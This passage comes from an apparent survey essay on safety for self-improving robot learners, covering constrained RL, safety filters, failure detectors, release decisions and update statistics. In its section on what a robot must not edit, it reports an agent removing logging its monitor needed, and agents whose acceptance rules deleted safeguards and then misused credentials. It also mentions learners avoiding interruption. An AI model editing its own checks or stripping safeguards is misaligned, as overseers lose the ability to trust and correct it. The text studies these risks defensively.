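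Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but the comparison then has to include predicted delayed effects. When a robot turns on a tap over a blocked sink, the flood comes later, and by then it would happen whether or not the robot did anything more.

Measuring the difference is no easier. A simple count of moved objects gives a shifted cup the same score as a broken one. Relative reachability, a method from 2018, penalises the robot for making situations harder to reach, so the penalty is far larger for breaking the cup than for moving it. The reset policy in *Leave no Trace* uses a similar idea to cancel actions that the robot probably could not undo. But the robot can easily put the blind resident's chair back, so a penalty for irreversible changes would hardly account for the harm of moving it.

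Attainable utility preservation, from 2019, penalises changes in the robot's ability to achieve a set of other goals, so its protection depends on which goals the designers choose. With any of these measures, a penalty weight λ that is too low has no effect, while one that is too high can make doing nothing the best policy. Researchers developed both methods mainly in small grid worlds, where a program can list every object and every possible action.

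Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to score every possible side effect in real settings. Human feedback can supply some of the missing judgements, but the researchers point out that a learner could also raise its score by changing people's preferences. They propose managing which incentives the training procedure reveals to the learner, as well as improving the rewards.

### Keeping old skills

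Adapting to new conditions can make a robot lose skills it learned earlier, which is called *forgetting*. This happens because training on new tasks changes the weights that store the old skills. The usual protection is *replay*, which mixes old recordings into the new training data. Another method averages the new weights with the old ones. Luo and colleagues report that large pretrained VLAs forget far less in simulation than small policies trained from scratch, and that seemingly lost skills often return after brief retraining.

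A robot that retains what it learned from earlier tasks may need less practice on later ones. The ACCRUE method carries small networks from one task to the next, which cut the robot time needed for training on later tasks by 31 to 68.5%.

However, what a robot has already learned can hinder relearning after its body changes. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), a simulated arm's shoulder joint froze, and the arm had to learn to reach its targets again. After 30,000 steps, a PPO learner that kept its old policy scored −47.5, while one that started from scratch scored −23.6, where higher is better. With a different fault and learning algorithm, the gap was only about two points.

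After a robot gets a new gripper, a stored force limit may no longer apply, but the strategy of letting go, backing off and grasping again may still work. Luo and colleagues therefore want robots to store each lesson with the conditions under which it worked, so that they can decide whether to reuse, adapt, retest or discard it.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A robot can avoid overwriting old skills if it adapts through memory alone. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable module to a VLA. The module keeps a memory of what the robot observed, what it did and what reward it received over several episodes of a task. As the robot adapts, this memory changes the VLA's internal representation of the scene, and therefore the robot's movements, while all the weights stay fixed.

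To teach the module to use such a memory, Shi and colleagues first train it on sequences of attempts arranged from worse to better. Some sequences come from successive stages of reinforcement learning in simulation. Others start with the robot's unaided attempts, followed by attempts in which a person controls the first third of the task, then the first two thirds, and finally all of it. The module learns how behaviour should change with experience by learning to predict the next actions in these sequences.

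VLRLA averaged 60.6% success on six simulated tasks not used in this training, compared with 53.3% for the original VLA and 60.8% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights. On the six training tasks, VLRLA raised success from 48.6% to 66.2%.

A physical robot arm had four successive episodes to put a fruit into a bowl or onto a plate, with 15 runs for each fruit.

| Successes | Original VLA | First episode | Second | Third | Fourth |
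|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (of 15) | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Starfruit (of 15) | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Grape (of 15) | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| All fruit (of 45) | 21 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 28 |

The robot did slightly worse than the original VLA at first, when its memory was empty, but better by the end. The final difference was seven successes in 45 runs, which could be due to chance.

Tests of the memory itself are more convincing. Shi and colleagues ran a simpler version of the system in simulation. When they erased the memory before each episode, success stayed near zero. When they supplied only the first episode's memory in every later episode, success rose once and then stopped improving. Loading a memory from an earlier run of the same task raised the starting success rate from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on another.

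In another physical test, the robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates and only one earned a reward. Its success rate rose after the first episode, once it had seen whether its choice earned a reward. The robot therefore needs a reliable reward signal after each episode, since rewarding a failure by mistake would steer it towards the wrong plate.

Erasing the memory restores the original behaviour, so a bad adaptation is easy to undo. But the robot also loses what it has learned unless the system saves the memory and reloads it when it is relevant. The physical tests changed the objects, the containers and the rewarded plate, so they don't show how well this kind of memory helps a robot adapt to worn fingers or a hot motor.

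## Keeping people and hardware safe while a robot practises

Erasing a robot's memory can undo a bad adaptation but not the damage the robot did while adapting. Learning requires attempts whose outcome nobody knows in advance, and some of them go badly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a policy that is safe after training may still cause harm while the robot collects its experience. Luo and colleagues note that a robot that breaks its gripper loses both the current trial and the ones that would have followed.

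An emergency stop does not always make a robot safe. A two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over, possibly onto somebody. An arm that goes limp while holding a pan of hot water drops it. An arm that freezes while pressing a person's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. A safe stop often requires one more controlled movement, and the right movement depends on the situation.

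### Accidents and allegations

Several accidents in 2026 involved humanoid robots, but no published account shows that the robot was changing its own policy at the time. In August, a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, according to *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026). "Training" here may only mean rehearsing with a finished program.

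In June, a humanoid performing martial arts in China's Xinjiang region was reported to have kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) says the robot was presumably a Unitree G1 and cites local reports that the child was not seriously hurt. Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, checking that the robot performed the kick correctly would not have prevented the accident. The robot needed to detect the child, or the organisers needed to keep the audience further away.

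In September, another humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was unhurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, which cites Reuters. If he relied on the remote to stop the robot, he had lost that safeguard before the second kick. The same article describes a robot in a Russian shop that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The footage does not show whether a program, a contact sensor or a remote operator caused the movements.

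Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He alleges that impact tests on one robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

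Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Robotics and Automation News says the gash was three-quarters of an inch deep, while Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* describes a quarter-inch gash. Figure AI says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls the allegations false.

These cases suggest how much harm one bad movement could do, which matters more when a robot is trying movements that nobody has tested. They do not show how often robots that learn cause accidents.

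### Limiting the average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* builds a safety limit into training. The robot receives a reward for doing the task and, separately, a *cost* for each unsafe event, such as a collision. Training then looks for the policy that

maximises expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the limit that the designers choose. Keeping the two numbers separate means that the designers do not have to decide in advance how much reward a collision should cancel.

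The protection is weaker because the limit applies to the expected value, which is an average. If each violation counts as 1 and *d* is 0.01 per trial, a robot that just meets the limit will average ten violations in 1,000 trials. If each trial independently has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The average is also the same whether ten violations happen in one trial or are spread over ten.

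Much depends on how the designers define the cost. If they assign a cost of 1 to both a bumped table and a bumped head, training treats them as equally bad. Many versions also discount later events, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of an equally harmful one at the start.

A common way to enforce the limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which trains the policy to maximise

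reward − λ × (cost − *d*).

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for unsafe events. Training raises it when the average cost is above *d* and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose a shortcut past a shelf earns 0.05 more reward but adds 0.02 expected collisions. At λ = 1 the shortcut is still better, because the penalty is only 0.02, but at λ = 4 the penalty is 0.08 and the longer route is better.

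But λ rises only after the robot has exceeded the limit, so the method needs violations to learn. Constrained Policy Optimization, from 2017, is instead designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. *Physical AI* notes that neither method guarantees the safety of an individual attempt, and that errors in estimating the cost can break even the average limit. Such errors are easy to make when violations are rare. For example, a robot with a true rate of 0.03 violations per trial has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without one.

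### SafeVLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to a VLA. Their simulated mobile robot had three types of task in furnished homes: finding an object, picking one up, and fetching one from another place. They drew on 150,000 room layouts and deliberately included five kinds of hazard:

- narrow corners where the robot can get stuck
- obstacles that have moved out of the camera's view
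- fragile objects close to the target
- precariously placed objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation added 1 to the safety cost. Zhang and colleagues set the limit on this cost at 20% of FLaRe's cost at the end of its training. FLaRe is an earlier method that trains only for task success. They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs directly from the reward.

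| Success rate and average safety cost per attempt | FLaRe | FLaRe with costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the combined cost of the three tasks by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, and succeeded slightly more often on each. The reduction did not come only from abandoning hard tasks. In a separate test with practically impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 because the robot kept colliding with things, while SafeVLA's was 2.2.

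The hazards in the training scenes mattered as much as the training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in plain single rooms without hazards, its penalty score for unsafe behaviour while finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

SafeVLA is much safer than FLaRe, but its limit is set relative to FLaRe, which is itself unsafe. For finding an object, 20% of FLaRe's cost allowed about 2.3 violations per attempt, which would be far too many near people. The paper gives two values for SafeVLA's cost at fetching, 8.084 and 8.984. Only the smaller is below 20% of FLaRe's measured cost on that task, so it is unclear whether the robot stayed within such a limit.

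When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the scenes, the cost of picking up an object rose nearly fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.82, even though the change made nothing in the room more dangerous. The higher cost is still well below FLaRe's in ordinary scenes, but the increase counts against their description of the safe behaviour as robust to changes in appearance.

The robot also did all this learning in simulation, where a collision harms nobody. Zhang and colleagues then ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or measure of unsafe behaviour for the physical test. SafeVLA is therefore evidence that training can make a policy more cautious before physical practice begins, but it doesn't show how to practise safely on hardware.

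Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that the Lagrangian method tends to leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Their method instead estimates which situations the robot can still keep safe, and trains it for reward in those situations and for recovery close to the unsafe ones. They report 57% lower safety costs on average across five benchmarks, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. However, the safety scores come from a vision-language model, and such models often miss problems that depend on contact.

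*SafeDojo* (2026) describes training a VLA inside a world model that predicts progress and collision risk, so the real robot avoids dangerous exploration. The protection depends on how well the model predicts collisions.

A low safety cost can also be misleading if the robot did little. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, tested policies that had no training on its tasks. Between half and four-fifths of their apparent safety came from attempts in which the robot never engaged with a task object. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests versions of SafeVLA, reports the success rate and the length of each attempt alongside the cost, because an attempt that ends early gives the robot less time to do something unsafe.

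### Filtering each movement

A *safety filter* checks each command just before it reaches the motors, and blocks or alters it if it would break a safety limit. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, *h*, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands for which

ḣ ≥ −α*h*,

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, *h* may shrink quickly. Close to the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

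Suppose a gripper is 0.5 metres from a person's hand and must stay at least 0.2 metres away. The margin *h* is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 metres. If the hand is still and the gripper approaches at speed *v*, then ḣ = −*v*. With α = 1 per second, the rule becomes −*v* ≥ −0.3, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.3 metres per second. If the policy commands 0.5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 0.3. When the gripper is 0.3 metres from the hand, the margin is 0.1 metres and the speed limit is 0.1 metres per second.

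A gripper that always moves at the permitted speed approaches the limit but never crosses it. Its distance from the limit shrinks from 30 centimetres to 11 after one second and to 4 after two.

This guarantee holds only if the filter has the current distance. If the camera data arrive 0.3 seconds late, a gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second has covered 9 centimetres in that time. The true distance is 0.41 metres and the speed limit should be 0.21 metres per second, but the filter still permits 0.3. The filter can allow for the delay by subtracting the distance the gripper covers during it, which gives *v* ≤ 0.3 − 0.3*v*, or a limit of about 0.23 metres per second.

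The effect of the delay also depends on α. With α = 1 and a still hand, a gripper that starts from rest would slow down in time even without the allowance. With α = 2 and the same delay, it would go about 3.5 centimetres past the limit.

If the hand also moves towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second, they come 24 centimetres closer in 0.3 seconds, leaving only 6 centimetres of margin. The rule would then require the arm to back away at 0.44 metres per second. If there is a wall behind the arm, or its motors can't reverse that quickly, it can't carry out any command that satisfies the rule.

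Luo and colleagues therefore treat the guarantee as depending on the robot's sensing, motors, delays and operating conditions. Some filters allow for bounded sensor errors, such as the one Zhou and colleagues describe for a Segway that relied on a camera. But a filter protects only what its designers included in *h*, so one that tracks only hands will not slow the arm for a child's head.

*VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, a filter of this kind that works with an existing VLA without retraining it. The paper criticises SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective that training balances against reward. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%. Safety and success may have improved together because hitting an obstacle can also spoil the task.

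### Practising where safety is already known

Robots can also extend their practice gradually from settings known to be safe. Suppose an arm carries a full cup at 0.2 metres per second, and the liquid stays at least 10 millimetres below the rim. If each extra 0.1 metres per second can reduce this clearance by at most 5 millimetres, any speed up to 0.4 metres per second is safe. The arm tries 0.3 and measures a clearance of 8 millimetres, which extends the safe range to 0.46 metres per second.

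Zhou and colleagues describe a 2016 method that tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A statistical model predicted how well each new controller setting would perform and estimated how uncertain that prediction was. The drone tried only settings that the model predicted would meet a safety threshold. Related methods also check that the robot can get back from wherever a trial takes it, because a robot in a safe position with no safe way out can't continue practising.

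All this assumes that small changes in a setting have small effects. But at some speed the liquid may begin to slosh in time with the arm, and the clearance may suddenly disappear. The known range can also go out of date if the cup is fuller or the floor is wetter than before. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the safe region may have to shrink as conditions change, and that the robot must pause physical exploration if no available trial is safe.

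Starting from known settings also limits what the robot can discover. If the best speed for carrying the cup lies beyond a range of unsafe speeds, the arm will never reach it in small safe steps. Engineers would have to find it in simulation or demonstrate it to the robot.

### Handing control to a backup

A *backup controller* takes over when the learned policy is about to do something dangerous. It is usually simpler and slower, and engineers have tested it more thoroughly. It might make a walking robot take a wide step and crouch, or make an arm lower its load onto a table.

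Luo and colleagues describe two systems with a backup controller. The Neural Simplex Architecture (2020) switches to a baseline controller when the learned one issues a potentially unsafe command. It retrains the learned controller while the system runs and later returns control to it. Its developers studied it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. In Recovery RL (2021), the backup is also learned. One network estimates the chance of a safety violation, and a recovery policy takes over when that chance passes a threshold. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a surgical robot.

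Both depend on switching to the backup while it can still succeed. A wheeled robot moving at 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 0.25 metres to stop. If it also takes 0.2 seconds to detect the danger, the total is 0.45 metres. A rule that switches to the brakes 0.5 metres from a person therefore leaves just enough room. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 0.7 metres and hits the person, although the rule and the backup both worked as designed. A learned backup, like a learned reset, can also misjudge an unfamiliar situation.

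### Raising an alarm

A *failure detector* warns that an attempt is going wrong so that the robot can stop, replan or call a person. *SAFE* (Gu, 2025) presents a detector for VLAs and tests it on three of them in simulation and on real robots. The detector computes a warning score from the policy's internal features and uses *conformal prediction* to set the threshold for raising the alarm.

Suppose the developers record the highest warning score from each of 99 successful attempts and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest of them. The next successful attempt then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This limit holds only if new attempts are made under the same conditions as the recorded ones. A retrained policy produces different features, so the old threshold may no longer keep false alarms to 5%.

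The 5% figure also covers only false alarms. Zhou and colleagues stress that the method does not guarantee that the detector will catch a failure or that intervening will be safe. If 20 of 1,000 attempts fail and the detector catches 80% of them, it raises 16 correct alarms and up to 49 false ones, and misses four failures. Operators who get about three false alarms for every real one may be tempted to raise the threshold, which would make the robot seem to need less help while more of its failures went unnoticed.

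An alarm also has to come early enough for a person to react. If that takes 1.5 seconds, a gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second will travel 45 centimetres in the meantime. Some systems, such as ThriftyDAgger, set their alarm thresholds to meet a target number of human interventions. This makes staffing predictable, but if the robot enters a more dangerous room, the number of calls for help stays near the target even though it should rise.

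### When protection slows or hides learning

Tight limits can make a robot learn more slowly or end up with a worse policy. When Zhang and colleagues lowered SafeVLA's cost limit from 20% to 10% of FLaRe's cost, violations fell further, but success also dropped slightly. Luo and colleagues warn that if a person or a backup takes over too readily, the robot learns little about the limits of its competence.

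A stricter safety limit can increase the total harm if it slows learning enough. If a robot needs 1,000 attempts to learn a task, with a 0.2% chance of an accident in each, developers should expect two accidents. If a stricter limit halves that chance but triples the attempts needed, they should expect three. The total should also include accidents during resets, recoveries and tests of policies that developers later reject.

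Interruptions can also distort learning. A robot that is rewarded only for finishing a task may learn to avoid situations where people stop it, even when they are right to do so. Luo and colleagues point out that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already avoid this bias, but others must be modified.

A filter that works well can hide an unsafe policy. Suppose one policy commands a dangerous movement in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and another does so in 300, and the filter stops 99% of these movements. The second policy will cause about three accidents in 1,000 attempts, and the first will cause about one in 100,000. Yet the second has a 74% chance of completing 100 attempts without an accident, so a test of that length could easily make the two look equally safe. If a sensor fails and the filter stops working, the second policy will cause about 300 accidents in 1,000 attempts, compared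 with about one for the first.

Zhou and colleagues therefore want logs to distinguish the commands the policy proposed from those the robot carried out. In this example, the logs would show about 30 filter corrections in 100 attempts, even if no accident occurred. The same record is necessary for training, for the same reason that logs have to mark human takeovers.

Developers can also penalise each correction during training. The policy would then learn to propose fewer dangerous movements, and the filter would catch the rest. *Physical AI* likewise describes constrained learning as a way to reduce how often a robot relies on intervention. But a robot can also reduce corrections by avoiding the task, so a falling correction rate shows improvement only if the robot is still attempting the same work.

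## Deciding whether a changed robot may run

Developers test filters, alarms and backup controllers with a particular version of a robot. A robot that keeps learning soon becomes a different version. Somebody then has to decide whether the earlier test results still apply and whether the new version may run.

### How a change can void old evidence

Suppose a robot arm's alarm catches 80% of failures in time. The arm then retrains and starts reaching for cups from the side instead of from above, which takes it past a shelf it had never come near. The alarm has not changed, but nobody knows how well it works beside the shelf.

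Retraining can also make an alarm such as SAFE unreliable, because it reads the policy's internal features. If the encoder changes, which is the part of the network that turns camera images into those features, the alarm may stay silent during a failure or go off constantly.

Retraining can also change the meaning of a command. Many policies output movements on a scale from −1 to 1, which software converts into physical units using statistics from the training data. If 1 meant 5 centimetres per second before retraining and means 8 afterwards, a filter that caps the output at 0.5 now permits 4 centimetres per second instead of 2.5. Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to recheck any limit stated in the old units.

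A revised reset may put the cup back correctly but leave the arm above the tray, where a person reaches in to replace objects. The reset still passes its own test, but the next attempt starts from an unsafe position.

### Skills can last when safety does not

Methods that prevent forgetting mostly protect a robot's ability to earn reward. A common one, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), estimates how important each weight was for an earlier task and penalises changes to it. The penalty for a weight θ is

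(λ/2) × *F* × (θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is the old value, *F* the estimated importance and λ the strength of the protection.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also preserves safety. One simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. A simulated arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The safety rules stayed the same throughout.

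| Method | Designed to preserve | Runner: forgetting | Runner: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Neither | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | Skills | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Safety | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | Both | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Forgetting here means the share of its reward gain on a task that the robot has lost when the task returns. EWC improved safety little on either robot. Safe EWC, which also subtracts penalties for unsafe behavior from the reward, had much lower penalties, but with this method the arm seldom completed its tasks.

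Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to keep a robot within a safety limit, but the arm's safety costs rose sharply when it switched from the tap task to the button task. They rose sharply again when it later returned to the button task, so the method had not preserved the safe behaviour the arm had already learned.

These results come from five training runs per method, and the arm's safety penalties varied enormously between runs and tasks. Coursey and colleagues also signaled each task change to the EWC methods and treated safety as a limit on the average penalty. A real robot may have to detect the change itself, and some accidents are unacceptable even once.

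In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem on a physical KUKA arm. They trained a policy in simulation to reach four targets without hitting the arm's joint limits, then adapted it on the real arm to one target at a time, with 100 attempts for each.

With elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and a reward only for reaching, the arm got slightly closer to its current target. But it also learned to speed up, overshot and hit its joint limits, and did not recover during training. The policy that EWC was protecting had learned to respect those limits.

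The full method, SCDA, also trains for safety during adaptation. The arm kept its skill and stayed safe in the conditions tested, though sometimes by slowing down or staying away from a target near a joint limit. In a harder task, successful grasps on the real arm rose from 20% to 60% and collisions stopped. Those percentages come from five training runs, so the rise may be from one successful grasp to three. SCDA also assumes that the real robot stays within the range of conditions covered in simulation, and it cannot detect when the robot leaves that range.

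### Keeping, measuring and permitting

Zhou and colleagues separate three decisions about a change. Keeping it means later versions of the robot start from it. Measuring it means using a test outside the system to find out whether it helped. Releasing it means allowing the changed version to operate physically under stated conditions and safeguards.

Whether a change helps with a task, whether the system keeps it and whether a robot may run it are separate decisions. A system may keep a faster way to carry a pan and build on it in simulation long before anyone lets a robot try it with hot water. A robot may also need permission for a restricted physical trial of a change the system has not yet kept, because the trial supplies the evidence for deciding whether to keep it. And if a change raises task success from 80% to 90% but also raises collisions from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100, the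 change helps with the task, but the new version should not run near people.

A changed robot can be safer than the previous version and still be dangerous. If the previous version injured somebody in 4% of attempts, halving that rate still leaves injuries in 2%. Zhou and colleagues want the release decision to cover the policy, camera processing, controls, alarm and backup controller as a whole, because parts that pass their own tests can fail when combined.

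Under their definition of self-improvement, a person may decide on release but not on which changes to keep.

### What the robot must not be able to edit

A robot that can change its own software could raise its score by changing the test, or remove a safeguard that slows it down. The two surveys together would put several things beyond its reach:

- the protected evaluator, including its test tasks, raw measurements and scoring rule
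- the rule for accepting changes
- the emergency stop, workspace limits and safety-critical calibration
- the authority to release a new version

The records that these checks rely on also need protection. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself, removed the logging that its hallucination detector needed. File and network permissions restrict an agent more reliably than written instructions do, because an agent that reads logs or web pages may come across conflicting instructions in them.

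The *verifier*, the part of the improvement procedure that decides which changes to keep, cannot settle whether a change to itself is an improvement. Suppose it rejects any grasp that squeezes a cup with more than 10 newtons, and a revision raises the limit to 15. A grasp at 14 newtons passes the new rule, which makes the revision look like a success, and fails the old one, which may have been too strict. Whether the higher limit is better depends on how many cups break, which neither rule measures.

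Zhou and colleagues therefore propose letting the old and new verifiers each select changes, then testing the resulting robots with the protected evaluator. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Luo and colleagues review, follows a simpler rule. It adopts a new evaluator only if the new one beats the current one on a fixed set of cases with known answers. In a simulated jumping task, the average jump was 36.5 centimetres under this rule and 30.6 centimetres with an evaluator that never changed.

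A bad verifier can do lasting damage. In one run of SEAR, a system in which an agent explores in simulation, the agent saved a success verifier that later passed 699 attempts, 91% of which had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without this verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

### Safeguards that disappear one at a time

A robot may be able to remove its own safeguards even if it cannot edit the rule for accepting changes. For example, a robot might slow down near people and also stop on contact. If it no longer slows down, the contact stop may still prevent injuries in every test, and the robot will finish its tasks sooner. The changed robot then scores better, even though it has lost its only protection against a broken contact sensor.

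So and colleagues studied this process in software agents with four overlapping written safeguards. In one case, an acceptance rule that checked for harm approved the deletion of three safeguards in a row. The final agent misused login credentials in 2.5% of runs, within the allowed 5%. When the researchers gave the same set of rules to a weaker language model, it misused credentials in 57.5% of runs.

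Larger tests sometimes made this worse. When a safeguard lowered task success by 15 percentage points, acceptance tests with 20 tasks kept all six agents protected, while tests with 40 tasks left all six unprotected. The larger tests more reliably detected that deleting the safeguard raised task success, so they approved the deletion more often.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. The first was to stop the agent from editing the safety text. The second was to test each proposed version repeatedly, with a different safeguard switched off each time, to see whether the remaining safeguards would be enough. For a physical robot, the second test should be run in simulation or with a dummy in place of a person. The study did not include robots, but a robot's harness can contain the same kind of overlapping rules.

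### How many trials a decision takes

Suppose the old version of a robot succeeds 90% of the time and the new one 95%. The number of trials needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5% (the *significance level*), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the *power*). For 90% and 95%, *n* is about 430. If each attempt takes two minutes including the reset, testing both versions takes about 29 hours. Telling 90% from 92.5% would take about 2,000 trials per version.

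It can help to run both versions from matching starting positions and count only the pairs in which one version succeeded and the other failed. Pairing the runs this way saves trials when some starting positions are harder than others. If the new version alone succeeded in 9 pairs and the old one alone in 2, the chance of a result at least this favourable with no real improvement is about 3%. *SAGE* (2026), an acceptance rule for software agents, also limits how many previously successful cases a change may cause to fail.

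Without a statistical test, a system keeps many changes that scored higher only by chance. *PACE* (2026) compared acceptance rules on software agents. In the controlled test, a rule that accepted any higher score accepted at least three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them were not real improvements. The two statistical rules accepted only the one change that helped.

But a cautious rule can also reject useful changes. In an artificial pushing task that Luo and colleagues describe, one very conservative rule accepted no updates. A less strict rule accepted 31.6% with 2,000 episodes per stage, yet the system learned best when it accepted every update. In another simulated study, accepting every revision made a robot's harness worse within a few rounds, while requiring each new version to beat the current one raised success from 51% to 67%. A strict rule seems to help most when many proposed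 changes are harmful.

A lower accident rate takes more trials to demonstrate. If a robot's true accident rate is 1 in 1,000 and trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without an accident is 0.999^*n*, which falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. The robot therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one accident occurs, it needs more than 4,700 trials in total. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an accident.

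At two minutes each, 3,000 trials take 100 hours. Sixteen robots could share the work and finish in just over six hours, but only if they all kept the same policy throughout. In a system like SOP, which can send new weights to a whole fleet in less than a minute, a version might be replaced long before its test ended. The trials must also resemble real use, because 3,000 attempts with the same cup in the same spot provide little evidence of what happens when a child walks past.

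### Risk that adds up

Small risks from individual updates can add up to a large risk over a robot's lifetime. If each of 50 updates has at most a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is at most 50%, the sum of the individual limits. This limit holds even if the risks are related. If the risks were independent and exactly 1% each, the chance would be about 39%.

To keep the total below 1%, each of the 50 updates could carry a risk of only 0.02%. No fixed allowance works for a robot that never stops learning, because any fixed amount eventually adds up to more than the limit. Developers could instead allow update number *k* a risk of

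1% / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

These allowances never add up to more than 1%, but the 50th update would get only about 1 in 255,000, which no practical number of physical trials could confirm.

Zhou and colleagues add that this total must include risk from rejected updates, resets and recoveries. Each bound must also stay valid as the robot changes, so an estimate made before its brakes wore down cannot count towards the total.

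The risk of wrongly accepting an update is different from the risk of an accident. A system that tests 50 useless changes at a significance level of 5% would accept two or three of them on average, but most of those may harm nobody.

### Why a reused test becomes weaker

Suppose a coding agent proposes 20 edits, none of which changes a robot's 90% success rate, and each edit gets 100 trials. On average, the best of them will score about 95%. This five-point gain comes entirely from picking the luckiest result, and in new trials the same edit will tend to score about 90%. Detecting a real gain of that size takes 430 trials per version.

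The problem can grow if every round uses the same 100 starting positions. The system keeps edits that happen to suit those positions, then builds further edits on top of them. It can overfit the test this way even if it never reads the test, because each result gives it a little information about which edits do well on the test.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes that the error rate of a standard acceptance test holds for one fixed candidate on new test items. One rule it compares uses half of the test items to choose a candidate and accepts that candidate only if it also wins on the other half. Another option is a stricter significance level. With 20 candidates, dividing the usual 5% by 20 raises the number of trials needed per version in the earlier example from about 430 to about 820.

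In RLE-Bench, a simulated benchmark that Luo and colleagues review, coding agents improved their robots on a test they could query, but the robots scored 19 to 41 points lower, out of 100, on hidden variations. Overfitting probably explains only part of this drop, because the hidden variations also tested robustness to new conditions.

Developers therefore need to limit how often the system receives results from a protected evaluator, as well as who can read the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues want developers either to reserve fresh trials for the final assessment or to correct the statistics for trials already used. On a physical robot, fresh trials take up some of the limited robot time available for practice.

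### What formal guarantees cover

Several methods offer a mathematical guarantee about an update, but each depends on particular assumptions.

*High-confidence policy improvement*, from 2015, limits the chance of accepting a new policy that performs below a chosen threshold. It uses recorded attempts by an earlier policy to estimate how well the new one would perform, giving more weight to attempts that the new policy would be more likely than the earlier one to make. It accepts the new policy only if a cautious estimate meets the threshold.

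These weights become unstable in long tasks. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of the 100 movements in a recorded attempt, that attempt gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few recordings can then dominate the estimate. The calculation also requires the probability of each movement, which is impractical to obtain from the flow-matching models that many VLAs use.

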